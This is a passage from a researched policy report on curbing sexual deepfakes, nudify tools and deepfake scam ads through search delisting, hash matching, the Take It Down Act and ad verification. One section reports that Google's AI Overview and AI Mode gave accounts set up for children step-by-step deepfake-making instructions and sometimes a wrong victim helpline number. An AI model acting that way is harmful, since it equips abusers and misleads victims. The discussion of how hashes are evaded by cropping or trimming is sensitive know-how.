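3. Google's software looks for duplicates of the image elsewhere in search and removes those too.
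4. Google tries to filter out all explicit results from similar searches about her, including pictures she has never reported.
5. Google counts the removals against the site. A site with a high volume of them drops in the rankings, along with its pages that nobody has complained about.

The last step, demoting sites, extended an older rule. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Search Algorithm Updates Around Deepfakes* (2024) compared Google's wording before and after the change. Google had already said it might demote sites because of removals of real intimate images or private details such as home addresses, and it added fake intimate images. Because demotion depends on successful removal requests, a site can keep its rank if its victims don't know about the pictures or can't face reporting them.

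In February 2026 Google made removal requests easier. *A simpler way to remove explicit images from Search* (Wong, 2026) describes a menu beside each image where the victim can select "It shows a sexual image of me." She can report several images on one form, follow the request on a tracking page, and choose whether to filter similar searches. She still has to look for the images before she can report them.

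Google doesn't seem to publish how many of these requests it receives or refuses. The best-known figure is from WIRED, which reported in March 2024 that Google had received more than 13,000 copyright complaints about roughly a dozen deepfake sites and had removed material in about 82% of cases. Those complaints used a different procedure, open only to people who own the rights to the original photograph or video, so someone whose friend took the picture may not qualify. The 82% is therefore not Google's approval rate for victims in general, and it doesn't measure how many people saw the pictures before Google removed them.

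### Lawful pages that a request could hide

Delisting can hide pages that the public has good reason to read. A newspaper article about a deepfake of a politician will name her, and someone who searches for her name may well be looking for that article. If Google granted every delisting request, she could have the article removed from search results along with the deepfake.

Google may keep a page in its results if the content is newsworthy. It can also use the partial removal in step 2, which hides an article from searches for one person's name but not from searches about the wider subject. The filter in step 4 applies only to explicit results. Higham writes that when a search combines a name with a request for deepfakes, Google tries to show news articles instead, where they exist.

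That works reasonably well for journalism, though it requires Google to judge newsworthiness in private. The problem is harder for adult performers. Higham admits that search engines cannot easily tell an actor's real nude scenes from a deepfake of the same actor. A filter that removes every explicit result for a performer's name would also hide her lawful work, so it is important that she can now decline the filter.

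Demotion raises a similar worry because it lowers the ranking of pages that nobody has reported. This affects few harmless pages on a site devoted to deepfakes, but a large forum could also receive many removals even if most of its pages are harmless. Google has not said how many removals count as a high volume or whether it adjusts for the size of the site.

### Bing's fingerprints and Google's delay

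A request to Google or Bing normally starts with a page's address, but adults can start with the image itself by using StopNCII, a service run by the British charity SWGfL. The person's device creates a fingerprint of the image, and participating companies receive only that fingerprint, which is used for hash matching.

Bing began using these fingerprints in 2024 to keep reported pictures out of its image results. Microsoft's *An update on our approach to tackling intimate image abuse* (2024) reports action on 268,899 images by the end of August that year. That is a large number for a pilot, and it suggests that Bing's image search had been showing many pictures that their subjects had already reported elsewhere. But the figure is a count of images, so a few widely copied pictures could account for much of it, and Microsoft did not say how many of the images were AI-made.

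In May 2026, Microsoft still described the work in Bing as a pilot. Its *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* (2026) announced that the company had extended matching to OneDrive, Xbox and the free version of Teams, but gave no newer figure for Bing.

Google was slower than Bing to adopt the fingerprints from StopNCII, which opened in late 2021. In April 2024 Google told British lawmakers that it had "policy and practical concerns about the interoperability of the database," according to *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. In *Developing a new partnership to combat non-consensual intimate imagery on Search*, Hunt (2025) promised in September 2025 that Google would start using the fingerprints "over the next few months." Google does not appear to have announced since then that it has started.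 Its concerns may have been genuine, but Bing, with a much smaller share of the world's searches, had started using the fingerprints a year before Google's promise.

Fingerprints still miss new deepfakes, and victims need a copy of the picture to make one, so a student who has only heard that a deepfake is circulating can't do so. Adam Dodge, founder of the advocacy group End Technology-Enabled Abuse, told Bloomberg that the system still leaves victims to report their own abuse, and that a company with Google's resources could do more without relying on them.

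### Whether demotion reduced visits

Google had already begun demoting deepfake sites in spring 2024, before the July announcement, and the first sign that this worked was a drop in their search traffic. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lowers Search Rankings Of Deepfake Porn Sites* (2024) quotes Bloomberg's analysis of American desktop traffic from search engines. In the first ten days of May, visits from search were 21% below the average for the previous six months at MrDeepFakes and 25% below it at the second-largest site.

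These are Similarweb estimates that cover all search engines together, though Google handles most searches. They cover only ten days and leave out phones, other countries and everyone who reached the sites directly. The effect on total visits was also smaller than the effect on search visits. Indicator reported that MrDeepFakes got 60% of its traffic in June 2024 from unpaid search. If that share is roughly right for American visitors too, a 21% fall in search visits would reduce all visits by about 13% (0.6 × 0.21). If half of the lost searchers typed in the address instead, the fall would be about 6%.

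Semrush, which estimates how prominently sites appear in search results, recorded a larger change. MrDeepFakes lost 11% of its visibility on Google between April and May, and by 1 August the loss looked closer to 40%, according to Search Engine Roundtable. These figures don't measure visits, and the 40% figure dates from the day after Google's announcement, so it mostly reflects what Google had done earlier in the year.

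Google's own figure is much higher. Higham writes that changes made in 2024 had cut exposure to explicit image results by more than 70% on searches specifically for deepfakes of a named person. Google measured this itself and did not publish its method. The figure does not cover searches without a name, such as "deepfake porn," or people who go straight to a site they know. A 70% fall on these searches is compatible with a 21% fall in search visits to one site, because a site can also get visitors from general searches and from people typing its name.

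The longest series of measurements ended when MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025. The best comparison over time since then comes from the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar. Its *Mindre synligt, stadig søgbart* (2025) reports searches for "deepfake porn" on three engines in February 2024 and October 2025, and counts how many of the first 100 results advertised sexual deepfakes or tools for making them.

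| Search engine | February 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 26 | 33 |
| Bing | 92 | 0 |
| DuckDuckGo | 65 | 0 |

Bing went from the worst of the three to showing none of the sites in its first hundred results. It may have delisted them or ranked them lower, and the difference hardly matters to most searchers. Google's count rose, but the sites appeared much further down the list than before, as one would expect from a company that chose demotion. This probably reduced visits, since few people read to the sixth page, though a determined searcher could still find such a site.

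Digitalt Ansvar suggests that the European Union's Digital Services Act may have helped. Google and Bing are subject to the Act's stricter duties for very large search engines. DuckDuckGo is not, but it improved as much as Bing, possibly because it takes many of its results from Bing. The organisation doubts that demotion alone meets the Act's requirement for effective measures and wants search engines to delist sites that openly advertise this material. In 2024 it complained to the Danish regulator, which passed the complaint to Ireland.

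In September 2025, search still supplied between 43% and 83% of visits to the deepfake sites that remained in Digitalt Ansvar's Google results, according to Similarweb's estimates. These shares are probably higher than for deepfake sites in general, because the researchers found the sites by searching. Even so, they are well above the 25% that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found for the largest nudify tools, whose customers more often return directly. Delisting should therefore hurt a site that displays deepfakes more than it hurts an established nudify tool.

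### Searching for the tools

Google's demotion rule largely misses nudify websites. As Alexios Mantzarlis pointed out in 2024, these sites usually don't host the pictures their customers make, so they receive few removals and keep their rank.

Four tests in 2025 and 2026 easily found nudify tools through search engines, though the results are hard to compare because the tests used different search terms. In a study reported by 404 Media, researchers searched for "deepnude," "nudify" and "undress app." Google, Yahoo and Bing all returned at least one result leading to a tool in the first 20, and Bing's first result was a tool each time. In the Netherlands, Offlimits' *10 Nudify websites examined* (2025) found that Google's first results included pages that list and promote nudify websites.

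Lai (2025) counted more precisely in *A year on*, written for Internet Matters, a British child safety organisation. In November 2025 she tried three search terms with broadband parental controls on and the search engines' filters set to moderate. Her table shows how many first-page results were nudify websites, excluding advertisements.

| Search term | Google | Bing | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nudify AI" | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 7 |
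| "undress AI" | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 7 |
| "declothing AI" | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 7 |

Only a month earlier, Bing had shown no tools in 100 results for "deepfake porn," so its good performance evidently did not extend to every search for nudify tools. The pattern also suggests why Lai found a page full of articles for "nudify AI." Journalists often use the word "nudify," which gives search engines plenty of articles to rank first, but hardly anyone except sellers writes "declothing." If so, the absence of tools from the "nudify AI" results owes more to news coverage than to any decision to hide them, and sellers can get around it by using a word that reporters don't.

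In 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue used simple searches and found links to nudify apps on the first page of results on Google, Bing and Yahoo. Many of the links were in articles recommending particular apps or Telegram bots, some of them on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. Even if a search engine delisted every tool, it would still lead people to these articles. The institute did not publish a count for each search, so its test can't show whether the first pages had improved since November.

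### Advertisements above the results

For a time, Google also sold advertisements for AI undressing tools. It had promised to ban all advertisements for services that make deepfake pornography, but in August 2024 Mantzarlis ran nine searches about undressing people with AI and found 15 different advertisements, which led to ten apps or websites. One of the sites offered an "AI outfit generator" that "lets you remove clothes." Another advertiser had run hundreds of advertisements that were mostly legitimate, but a couple were for an undressing tool.

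Google told 404 Media that it had permanently suspended the advertiser and that its rules prohibited such services from advertising. Mantzarlis thought the advertisements had got through by mistake and that Google was not making much money from them. That seems fair, although Google reviews advertisements before showing them and could have tried the same nine searches.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that the biggest nudify websites now get almost no visits from paid search results. Small sellers are more likely to advertise, but Lai left advertisements out of her counts, so it would be useful to repeat Mantzarlis's searches.

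### Answers written by AI

Google's and Microsoft's chatbots refuse the kind of request their search engines fulfil. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue plainly asked six chatbots for a list of nudify apps, all six declined, including Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. A disguised request might get further. It's awkward for Google that its search engine puts such a list near the top of the page when Gemini won't provide one.

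The AI answers inside Google Search may have weaker safeguards than Gemini. Between May and July 2026, testers for Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) used accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. They tried AI Overview, a summary above the ordinary results that users can't switch off, and AI Mode, which works like a chatbot. Both gave step-by-step instructions for making deepfakes, even though Google's filter for explicit content was on.

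This part of the test used 132 prompts, which also covered voice cloning, the law and help for victims. The finding suggests that a filter built to hide pornography can miss written instructions because they contain no pornography. It does not establish that Google's AI would help a child make a fake nude of a classmate, since a deepfake need not be sexual. The AI answers also sometimes gave the wrong telephone number for the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American organisation that helps victims. Google told Common Sense Media that it had made changes to address some of the prompts.

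### What the attorneys general asked for

The 47 attorneys general who wrote to payment companies in August 2025 also wrote to search engines, according to NAAG's *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms* (2025). In that letter, dated 22 August, the State Attorneys General (2025) asked Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to describe how they restrict deepfakes and the tools for making them, and to commit to doing more.

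Researchers found that a search for "undress apps" returned the apps, with no warning beyond the occasional blurred thumbnail. They contrasted this with searches for how to build a bomb, which mostly return official pages and encyclopedia articles, and searches for suicide methods, which bring up a crisis line.

The comparison with searches about explosives works well for warnings, which would barely inconvenience a journalist or a worried parent, but less well for ranking. Search engines have many reliable pages about explosives to put first, but for a phrase like "declothing AI" they may have to remove the sellers and show a short page. That would be a perfectly good result, though search engines would have to accept sometimes returning nothing.

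The letter made no legal threat. The attorneys general stressed the companies' First Amendment rights, and Section 230 strongly protects search engines that link to other people's websites. Microsoft declined to comment on the letter, according to Missoula Current. Lai ran the test three months later in Britain, so it doesn't show whether the companies changed their American results, but it gives little reason to think they did.

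### Australia's search codes

Australia has gone further by imposing enforceable codes on search engines. The first took effect in March 2024 and covers the most serious material, including child sexual abuse images. Search engines must take steps to keep such images, including AI-made ones, out of their results and to prevent their own AI functions from generating them. The online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, had sent back an early draft because it did not cover AI built into search.

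A second code, meant to keep children away from pornography and other adult material, took effect on 27 December 2025. It requires search engines to check the ages of logged-in users and apply the strictest filter to those who are probably under 18. For users who are not logged in, they must blur pornographic images by default.

The second code protects the person searching more than the person in the picture. It treats pornographic images the same whether or not the woman shown consented, so an adult can still find an intimate deepfake of another adult. A nudify website with no explicit pictures on its home page may not trigger the blurring. A better remedy for adult victims in Australia is the eSafety Commissioner's separate power to order a website or its host to take down an intimate image.

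## The Take It Down Act and removal of images within 48 hours

Under the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, the victim starts the removal process by sending a request directly to the platform. If the platform ignores it, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can seek penalties. The Act also made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made.

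### The crime of publishing

The ban on publishing took effect at once, while platforms got a year to prepare, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains. The text of the US Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) calls an intimate deepfake a "digital forgery" if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture. Knowingly publishing one of an adult is a crime under these conditions:

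- She did not consent to its publication.
- She had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting.
- It is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher meant to harm her, or did harm her.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the picture shows a child. Someone who threatens to publish a forgery of an adult, for instance to extort money, can get up to 18 months.

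Like California's AB 621, the Act does not cover someone who makes a picture unless he publishes it or threatens to. Its definition of a forgery may also leave a loophole, because a defendant could argue that nobody would mistake a picture visibly labeled "made with AI" for a real one, even though the label would do little to help the victim.

The Act uses a 2022 law's definition of "intimate", which is about as narrow as AB 621's, so the Act would not cover most of the bikini and costume pictures that people made with Grok.

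### Which services have to remove images

A removal request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details and a short statement of the victim's good-faith belief that she did not consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies.

The duty applies to a "covered platform," which is a website, app or online service that is open to the public and either mainly provides a forum for what users post or publishes or hosts non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of its business. The Act excludes broadband providers, email and most sites that choose their own content, such as a newspaper with a comment section. It does not mention app stores or search engines.

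The removal duty probably doesn't cover app stores. They mainly offer developers' software, and a listing for a nudify app is not an intimate picture of anyone, so a victim would have nothing to report. The FTC did remind Apple about the Act, but Apple also runs services on which people exchange pictures, such as iMessage. The privacy professionals' association IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement* interprets the Act's definition of a covered platform as applying to each service separately, though it notes that how the FTC interprets "service" is still unclear.

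The removal requirement probably doesn't cover search engines either, since they mostly link to pages on other sites. A lawyer could try to stretch the words "curate" and "make available" to fit a search index, but would still have to show that supplying non-consensual images was a regular part of the search engine's business. Google already accepts delisting requests, so coverage would mainly affect how quickly it has to act on them.

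Private messages are more clearly covered. The definition includes "messages" among the things users post, and the FTC chairman's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, sent to large platforms in May 2026, lists messaging services as covered by the Act. But a platform only has to remove images "published" on it, and a messaging company could argue that a picture sent to one person has not been published.

The FTC also applies the Act to some nudify tools. On 20 May 2026 it warned 12 websites that offer them, without naming the sites publicly, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). In its *TIDA Nudify Warning Letter Template* (2026), the FTC objects to the lack of a process for requesting removal, not to the undressing itself. A nudify site could apparently satisfy the FTC by adding a form and honouring the requests it receives. Few victims would use the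 form, since they would first have to learn which site had made the picture. Banning the tools requires a different kind of law, such as those in Minnesota and the European Union.

### How X handled reports before the Act

Before the Act, a platform that ignored a report of an intimate deepfake usually faced no federal penalty. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested how much this mattered on X. They generated nude pictures of five women who do not exist and used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, for a total of 50 posts.

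The researchers then posed as the women. They reported 25 posts through X's form for non-consensual nudity, writing that the photo showed them and was posted without their consent. They reported the other 25 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), writing that they owned the copyright and did not consent.

| | Copyright reports | Non-consensual nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
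| Posts removed | 25, all within 25 hours | 0 in three weeks |
| Accounts that had posted them | All five temporarily suspended | No action against any of the five |

X's own policy at the time called for immediate and permanent suspension of anyone who first posted such an image. X enforced copyright law but ignored its own rule, probably because of money. A platform that ignores a valid copyright notice can lose its protection from an infringement lawsuit, and Section 230 does not help it there. Ignoring the nudity form cost X nothing. Qiwei Li, who led the study, concluded that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't" (quoted in Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*).

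The two kinds of report differed in other ways. X's nudity form asked for official identification, which the copyright form did not. X also allows consensual pornography, so a moderator who received a nudity report had to judge consent, and the posts had hashtags such as "#porn" that made them look like ordinary adult content. These differences could explain slow or inconsistent removals, but they are a much weaker explanation for why 25 reports got no response in three weeks.

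The audit covers only one platform in 2024 and only pictures of young white women, so it can't give a removal rate for social media in general. Still, its evidence on incentives is about as clear as a small experiment can provide.

Copyright is a poor substitute for a privacy law, the subject of a companion study, *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). A victim may not own the original photograph. X also passes the details in a copyright complaint, including the victim's full name and street address, to the person who posted the picture, and few women would want to give those details to someone who has just published a fake nude of them.

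### Enforcement since May 2026

Platforms had to comply by 19 May 2026. That day the FTC (2026) opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, for complaints about platforms that ignore valid removal requests or offer no way to make them. The week before, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had written to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok and X.

Ferguson's letter is more detailed than the Act. It advises platforms to accept requests from people without an account and to give each request a tracking number, and it warns of civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. If X ignored 25 valid requests from real women today and each counted as one violation, it could owe about $1.3 million. X could afford that, but the sum would grow with each ignored request.

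Most large platforms at least have a reporting form. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* found some way to report an intimate deepfake on 15 of 16 services, which its reporters checked three times in the week before the deadline. The exception was Apple's App Store, which may not need one. X had added an option that names the Act. But some forms were hard to reach. Bluesky's required an account, and Rachel Keels, a Cornell Tech student, found that ads for paid removal services could push the platforms' own forms down the search results.

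There is far less evidence about what happens after a victim fills in the form. Meta told Indicator that it had been complying for several months before the deadline, but it gave no removal times. In September the FTC told victims to complain if 48 hours had passed without action (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026), and in October it announced a session for librarians (*Understanding the Take It Down Act*, 2026). By early December the FTC had apparently not sued any platform under the Act or published a count of complaints. No court seems to have ruled on the removal duty, and nobody appears to have repeated the audit of X.

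Six months is a short time for a federal agency to investigate a company and bring a case, so the lack of lawsuits doesn't mean platforms are complying or the FTC has lost interest. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, predicted in May that enforcement would depend on politics and that X, which is close to the administration, might face few consequences whatever it did. A lawsuit against X would be good evidence against that prediction.

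The Act will probably be least effective where victims have the least control. Indicator points out that many intimate deepfakes circulate as disappearing messages in private groups the victim cannot see, or on sites whose operators have no intention of complying.

### Hash matching and StopNCII

Removing one post does not stop somebody from uploading the picture again. In their pretests, Li and colleagues found that X left duplicates up even when the same account had posted both copies. Hash matching can deal with this, and the main shared system for adults is StopNCII, which SWGfL developed with Meta. According to StopNCII's *FAQ*, it works as follows:

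1. The victim selects the picture or video on her own phone or computer. She must have been at least 18 when it was taken.
2. Software on her device calculates a fingerprint, called a hash. She gets a case number and PIN, and does not have to give her name.
3. Her device sends only the hash to StopNCII, which passes it to participating companies.
4. Each company calculates hashes for the pictures its users upload and compares them with the list.
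5. If one matches, the company checks the uploaded picture against its own rules and removes it if it breaks them.

The picture stays on her device because having to hand an intimate image to another company is, according to SWGfL, a major barrier to seeking help. StopNCII also has no collection of nude pictures for anyone to steal. But StopNCII can't check what people submit, so someone could hash a politician's embarrassing but lawful photograph. The company's check in step 5 guards against this.

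For photographs, StopNCII uses methods called PDQ and PhotoDNA. PDQ shrinks the picture, ignores its colours and turns the broad pattern of light and dark into 256 ones and zeros. A copy saved at a different size or quality will usually differ from the original in only a few positions, whereas two unrelated pictures differ in about 128. A platform can therefore count two pictures as a match if they differ in no more than a set number of positions, often 31. Heavy cropping or a strong filter can push a copy past that limit.

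Videos have weaker protection. StopNCII uses MD5 for them, which produces a completely different hash if even one byte of the file changes, so trimming a second from a video is enough to prevent a match.

Hashing one deepfake of a woman does not protect her from the next, because the hash describes only that picture. A new deepfake made from another photograph of her gets an unrelated hash that isn't on any list. A man with a nudify app can make new pictures faster than she can find and hash them.

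StopNCII's participants include Microsoft and, according to Engadget's *TikTok and Bumble join anti-revenge-porn initiative*, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Bumble. StopNCII does not work on encrypted messaging services, because the companies running them cannot see the pictures their users send. Children can use a separate service, Take It Down, which has the same name as the Act.

The Act does not require any company to join StopNCII. It covers only "known identical" copies of a reported image, so a platform may be able to leave a cropped version up until the victim reports that too. Ferguson's letter asks platforms to "consider" using hashes to stop a picture from reappearing and sharing those hashes with StopNCII. Requiring large platforms to do both would help victims more than shortening the deadline, because each report would then protect the victim on many services at once.

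### Wrongful removals and encrypted messages

The main objection to the Act is that it gives platforms a reason to remove lawful pictures. Pfefferkorn told Indicator that the short deadline, the large fines and the immunity for mistaken removals encourage platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never." She worries about malicious reports against trans people, sex workers who consented to their pictures, and political speech. Trump gave critics an example when he told Congress he would use the law for himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online."

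The Act gives platforms a financial incentive to remove reported pictures even when it probably doesn't cover them. Suppose a moderator thinks there is a 2% chance that the Act covers a reported picture. Leaving it up carries an expected penalty of up to about $1,060 (0.02 × $53,088), while removing it costs the platform almost nothing. The real risk is much smaller, because the FTC would have to find out and bring a case, and the Act punishes only a failure to "reasonably comply." But careful review also costs money, and a platform with thousands of reports will be tempted to skip it.

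The Act has no specific penalty for a false report and gives the user who posted the picture no right to appeal. Copyright law has both, at least on paper, since someone who knowingly files a false notice can be liable for damages and the user can send a counter-notice. It is hard to see why Congress left these out. A platform could still remove the picture within 48 hours and hear the appeal afterwards.

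The Act also raises concerns about encryption. According to All About Cookies' *Take It Down Act Goes Into Full Effect May 19*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and more than 20 other organisations objected to how Congress wrote the law. The Act exempts email but not encrypted messaging, and a company that cannot read its users' messages cannot search them for copies. The company could argue that it has to remove only copies it knows about, and that breaking its own encryption is not a "reasonable" effort. That seems the better reading, but a small company might prefer to scan messages rather than defend that reading in court.

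Supporters of a removal duty can point to the audit, in which voluntary rules achieved nothing. They also have a good argument about time, since research cited by Li and colleagues found that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours. A picture that stays up for the full 48 has probably already reached most of the people who will see it. Removing a lawful photograph by mistake is also easier to correct than leaving up a fake nude that a woman's classmates will remember. SWGfL thinks the remaining question about hash matching is how quickly platforms can adopt it.

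The case for a fast deadline is stronger than the case against it, but it doesn't justify leaving out protections against false reports. Li, whose audit is the best evidence for the law, expects it to cause some collateral damage. She adds that survivors still have to start again when the pictures reappear on another site. Nobody has published figures on wrongful removals since May, so it is unknown how common they are.

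In February 2026 the British government proposed its own 48-hour limit, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, which would deter a large platform far more than the US penalty of $53,088 per violation. Australia's eSafety Commissioner can order a service to remove an intimate image within 24 hours. An official reviews each complaint first, which reduces the harm false reports can do but limits how many cases the office can handle.

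## Scam advertisements with faked celebrities

The Take It Down Act covers only intimate images, so it does not apply to a faked video of a celebrity recommending an investment. Such a video harms both the celebrity and the viewer who believes it and sends money. But the scammer usually pays a platform to show it, so the platform could identify the scammer and refuse the payment.

### From the advertisement to the chat group

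A typical scheme begins with an advertisement on Facebook or Instagram in which a business leader, politician or doctor seems to recommend an investment or a cure. People who click on it usually reach a fraudulent web page that may ask for their payment details, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Others join a chat group, where the scammers have time to win their trust. In 2025, AI-made videos of the investment strategist Abby Joseph Cohen drew people from Instagram advertisements into fraudulent WhatsApp groups (Fortune, 2025). *Mark Cuban Accuses Facebook of Running AI Deepfake Scams* (da Costa) describes a similar health scam, in which Facebook advertisements about diabetes used a fake Mark Cuban, an American investor.

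Police in Taiwan have categorized the people pictured in the scam advertisements that platforms removed there. Prominent business figures appeared in 45% of the advertisements, media or YouTube personalities in 25%, industry leaders or tycoons in 14% and politicians in 2%, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

Official loss figures are large, but they don't separate AI scams from other scams. Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that started on social media, up from $260 million in 2020, according to FTC figures in Xcelcor's *What did the EU find about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram?* (2026). They reported losing more to scams that started on Facebook than on any other platform. The FTC total covers scams that began with ordinary posts or messages as well as ads. According to da Costa, the FBI's figure for people over 60 is $7.7 billion in 2025, but it covers fraud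 of every kind. Many victims could not say whether a video was AI-made, so any dollar figure for "deepfake advertising losses" is a guess.

### Reuters and Meta's internal documents

The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces a series of stories about internal Meta documents that Reuters published in November and December 2025. According to the most quoted figure, Meta expected to earn 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion, from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The figure therefore includes advertisements for illegal casinos and prohibited medical products as well as scams.

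Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the $16 billion estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said that it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give a better one. Rima Amin, a Meta manager, gave one at a London conference in early 2026, saying that real scams "might" have brought in 3–4% of revenue, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026). On revenue of $164.5 billion, that is $4.9 billion to $6.6 billion. Another leaked document put the income from "higher risk" scam advertisements, those with clear signs of fraud, at about $7 billion a year. Meta's correction is therefore a fair objection to the $16 billion estimate, but it roughly confirms the $7 billion one.

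Meta also estimated that it showed users higher-risk scam advertisements 15 billion times a day. With more than three billion people using its services daily, that is four or five times per person. The estimate fits the revenue figure reasonably well, since $7 billion a year would mean about $1.30 per thousand appearances, a low but believable price for advertising shown worldwide.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software put the chance of fraud at 95% or more. If the software accurately rated 100 advertisers at 90%, 90 of them would be fraudsters, and all 100 could keep advertising. Meta instead charged such advertisers more in its auctions. Stone said that tests of this surcharge showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue, so it probably did some good, though Meta also earned more from each scam advertisement it still sold. The high threshold protects the ten honest businesses,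 but Meta could also have protected them by asking all 100 advertisers to prove who they were.

Meta also gave known offenders leeway. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes. In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

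### The privileges of Chinese resellers

Meta treats its Chinese resellers more leniently than other advertisers. These resellers include GatherOne, which also placed nudify advertisements. When Meta's software flags an ordinary customer's advertisement, Meta often takes it down immediately. A reseller's flagged advertisement keeps running until a person reviews it, which can take days or may never happen. According to one Meta document, the delay was long enough for scammers "to accomplish their objectives."

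Meta calculated that 19% of its Chinese revenue, which reached $18.4 billion in 2024, came from advertisements for scams and other banned content, or about $3.5 billion. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of that year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. This seems more damaging than the 10% estimate, because Meta had found a way to halve the share and stopped using it. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China. He added that Meta had stopped 46 million advertisements from its Chinese partners in 18 months.

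Jeff Horwitz of Reuters tested the system by telling three smaller agencies that he wanted to run banned advertisements. Each set up an account for $30 or less. Two of them got the accounts from GatherOne and a unit of Cheetah Mobile, another of Meta's main Chinese partners. His advertisements offered a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. They ran for a week and reached over 20,000 people.

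In its broader defence, Meta (2026) reports that it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. But many people can see an advertisement before anyone reports it, so the 92% figure has the same weakness as Meta's removal figures for nudify apps. Stone also cited a 58% fall in user reports of scam advertisements over 18 months. Scam advertisements may really have declined, but people also stop reporting when nothing happens. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters' messages.

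### Matching faces

Face matching is Meta's most specific measure against faked celebrities. When an advertisement looks suspicious, software compares the face in it with pictures of public figures. Celebrities often appear in real advertisements, so a match doesn't prove fraud, and Meta also has to judge the text, the link and the account.

In Taiwan, Meta uses face matching to protect people such as Morris Chang and Jensen Huang, the founders of the chip companies TSMC and Nvidia, according to mashdigi's *Meta removed 780 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan!*. The headline overstates the article's own figure, 7.8 million, by a factor of 100. That figure covers all of Meta's measures against scam advertisements there, so it doesn't show how well face matching works. Neither Meta nor the government has published how many fakes face matching catches or how often it blocks a celebrity's real advertisement.

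Face matching doesn't catch a scammer who invents a doctor or a fund manager, because the face belongs to nobody on the list. Meta's written rules can also miss scams that use a famous person. In April 2025, staff found $250,000 of cryptocurrency scam advertisements from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister, and noted that current policies would not flag it. Stone said Meta removed the advertisements for other reasons.

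### Checking who pays

Advertiser verification doesn't depend on recognising anybody in the video. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it said it had verified more than 90%. For financial advertisements, an identity check alone is rather weak, because a fraudster can pass it with a real passport. Google therefore has separate verification rules for financial advertisers in a growing number of countries, including Ireland and New Zealand, according to PPC Land. Meta introduced a similar check in India in June 2025, tied to the country's securities regulator.

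Some evidence suggests that Google's approach works better. An internal Meta review of forums where fraudsters discuss their trade concluded that "it is easier to advertise scams on Meta platforms than Google." In Taiwan, Meta removed 26,074 scam advertisements in the second quarter of 2025, while Google removed 418. The gap is probably too large for verification alone to explain. The two companies also sell different kinds of advertising, and police may look harder at Facebook.

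Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion on 2024 sales. It could do this in any country within six weeks, but chose to do so only where the law required it. Verified advertisers brought in 55% of its advertising revenue in 2024 and 70% by late 2025, and Meta promised to reach 90% by the end of 2026. It says the other 10% will come from low-risk businesses "like your local ice cream shop." Since 10% of Meta's 2025 revenue would be more than $20 billion, it matters whether Meta can tell which advertisers are low-risk.

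### Taiwan's experiment

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 requiring platforms to verify financial advertisers. Dissatisfied with the results, it passed a stricter law in July 2024. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains the new law, which covers Google, LINE, Meta and TikTok. Since 1 January 2025, each platform has had to verify and name both the advertiser and whoever is paying for the ad. It must also remove a suspected scam within 24 hours of learning about it.

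Meta's staff expected the law to bring fines of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta estimated that advertisements breaking its rules brought in $342 million a year in Taiwan, or 18% of its advertising sales there, which implies total sales of about $1.9 billion. Fines on about 10,600 unverified scam advertisements would have equaled that total, and the government's scanner had found several times that many in a single week of 2024. Staff concluded that leaving Taiwan would cost less than disobeying the law, and Meta complied.

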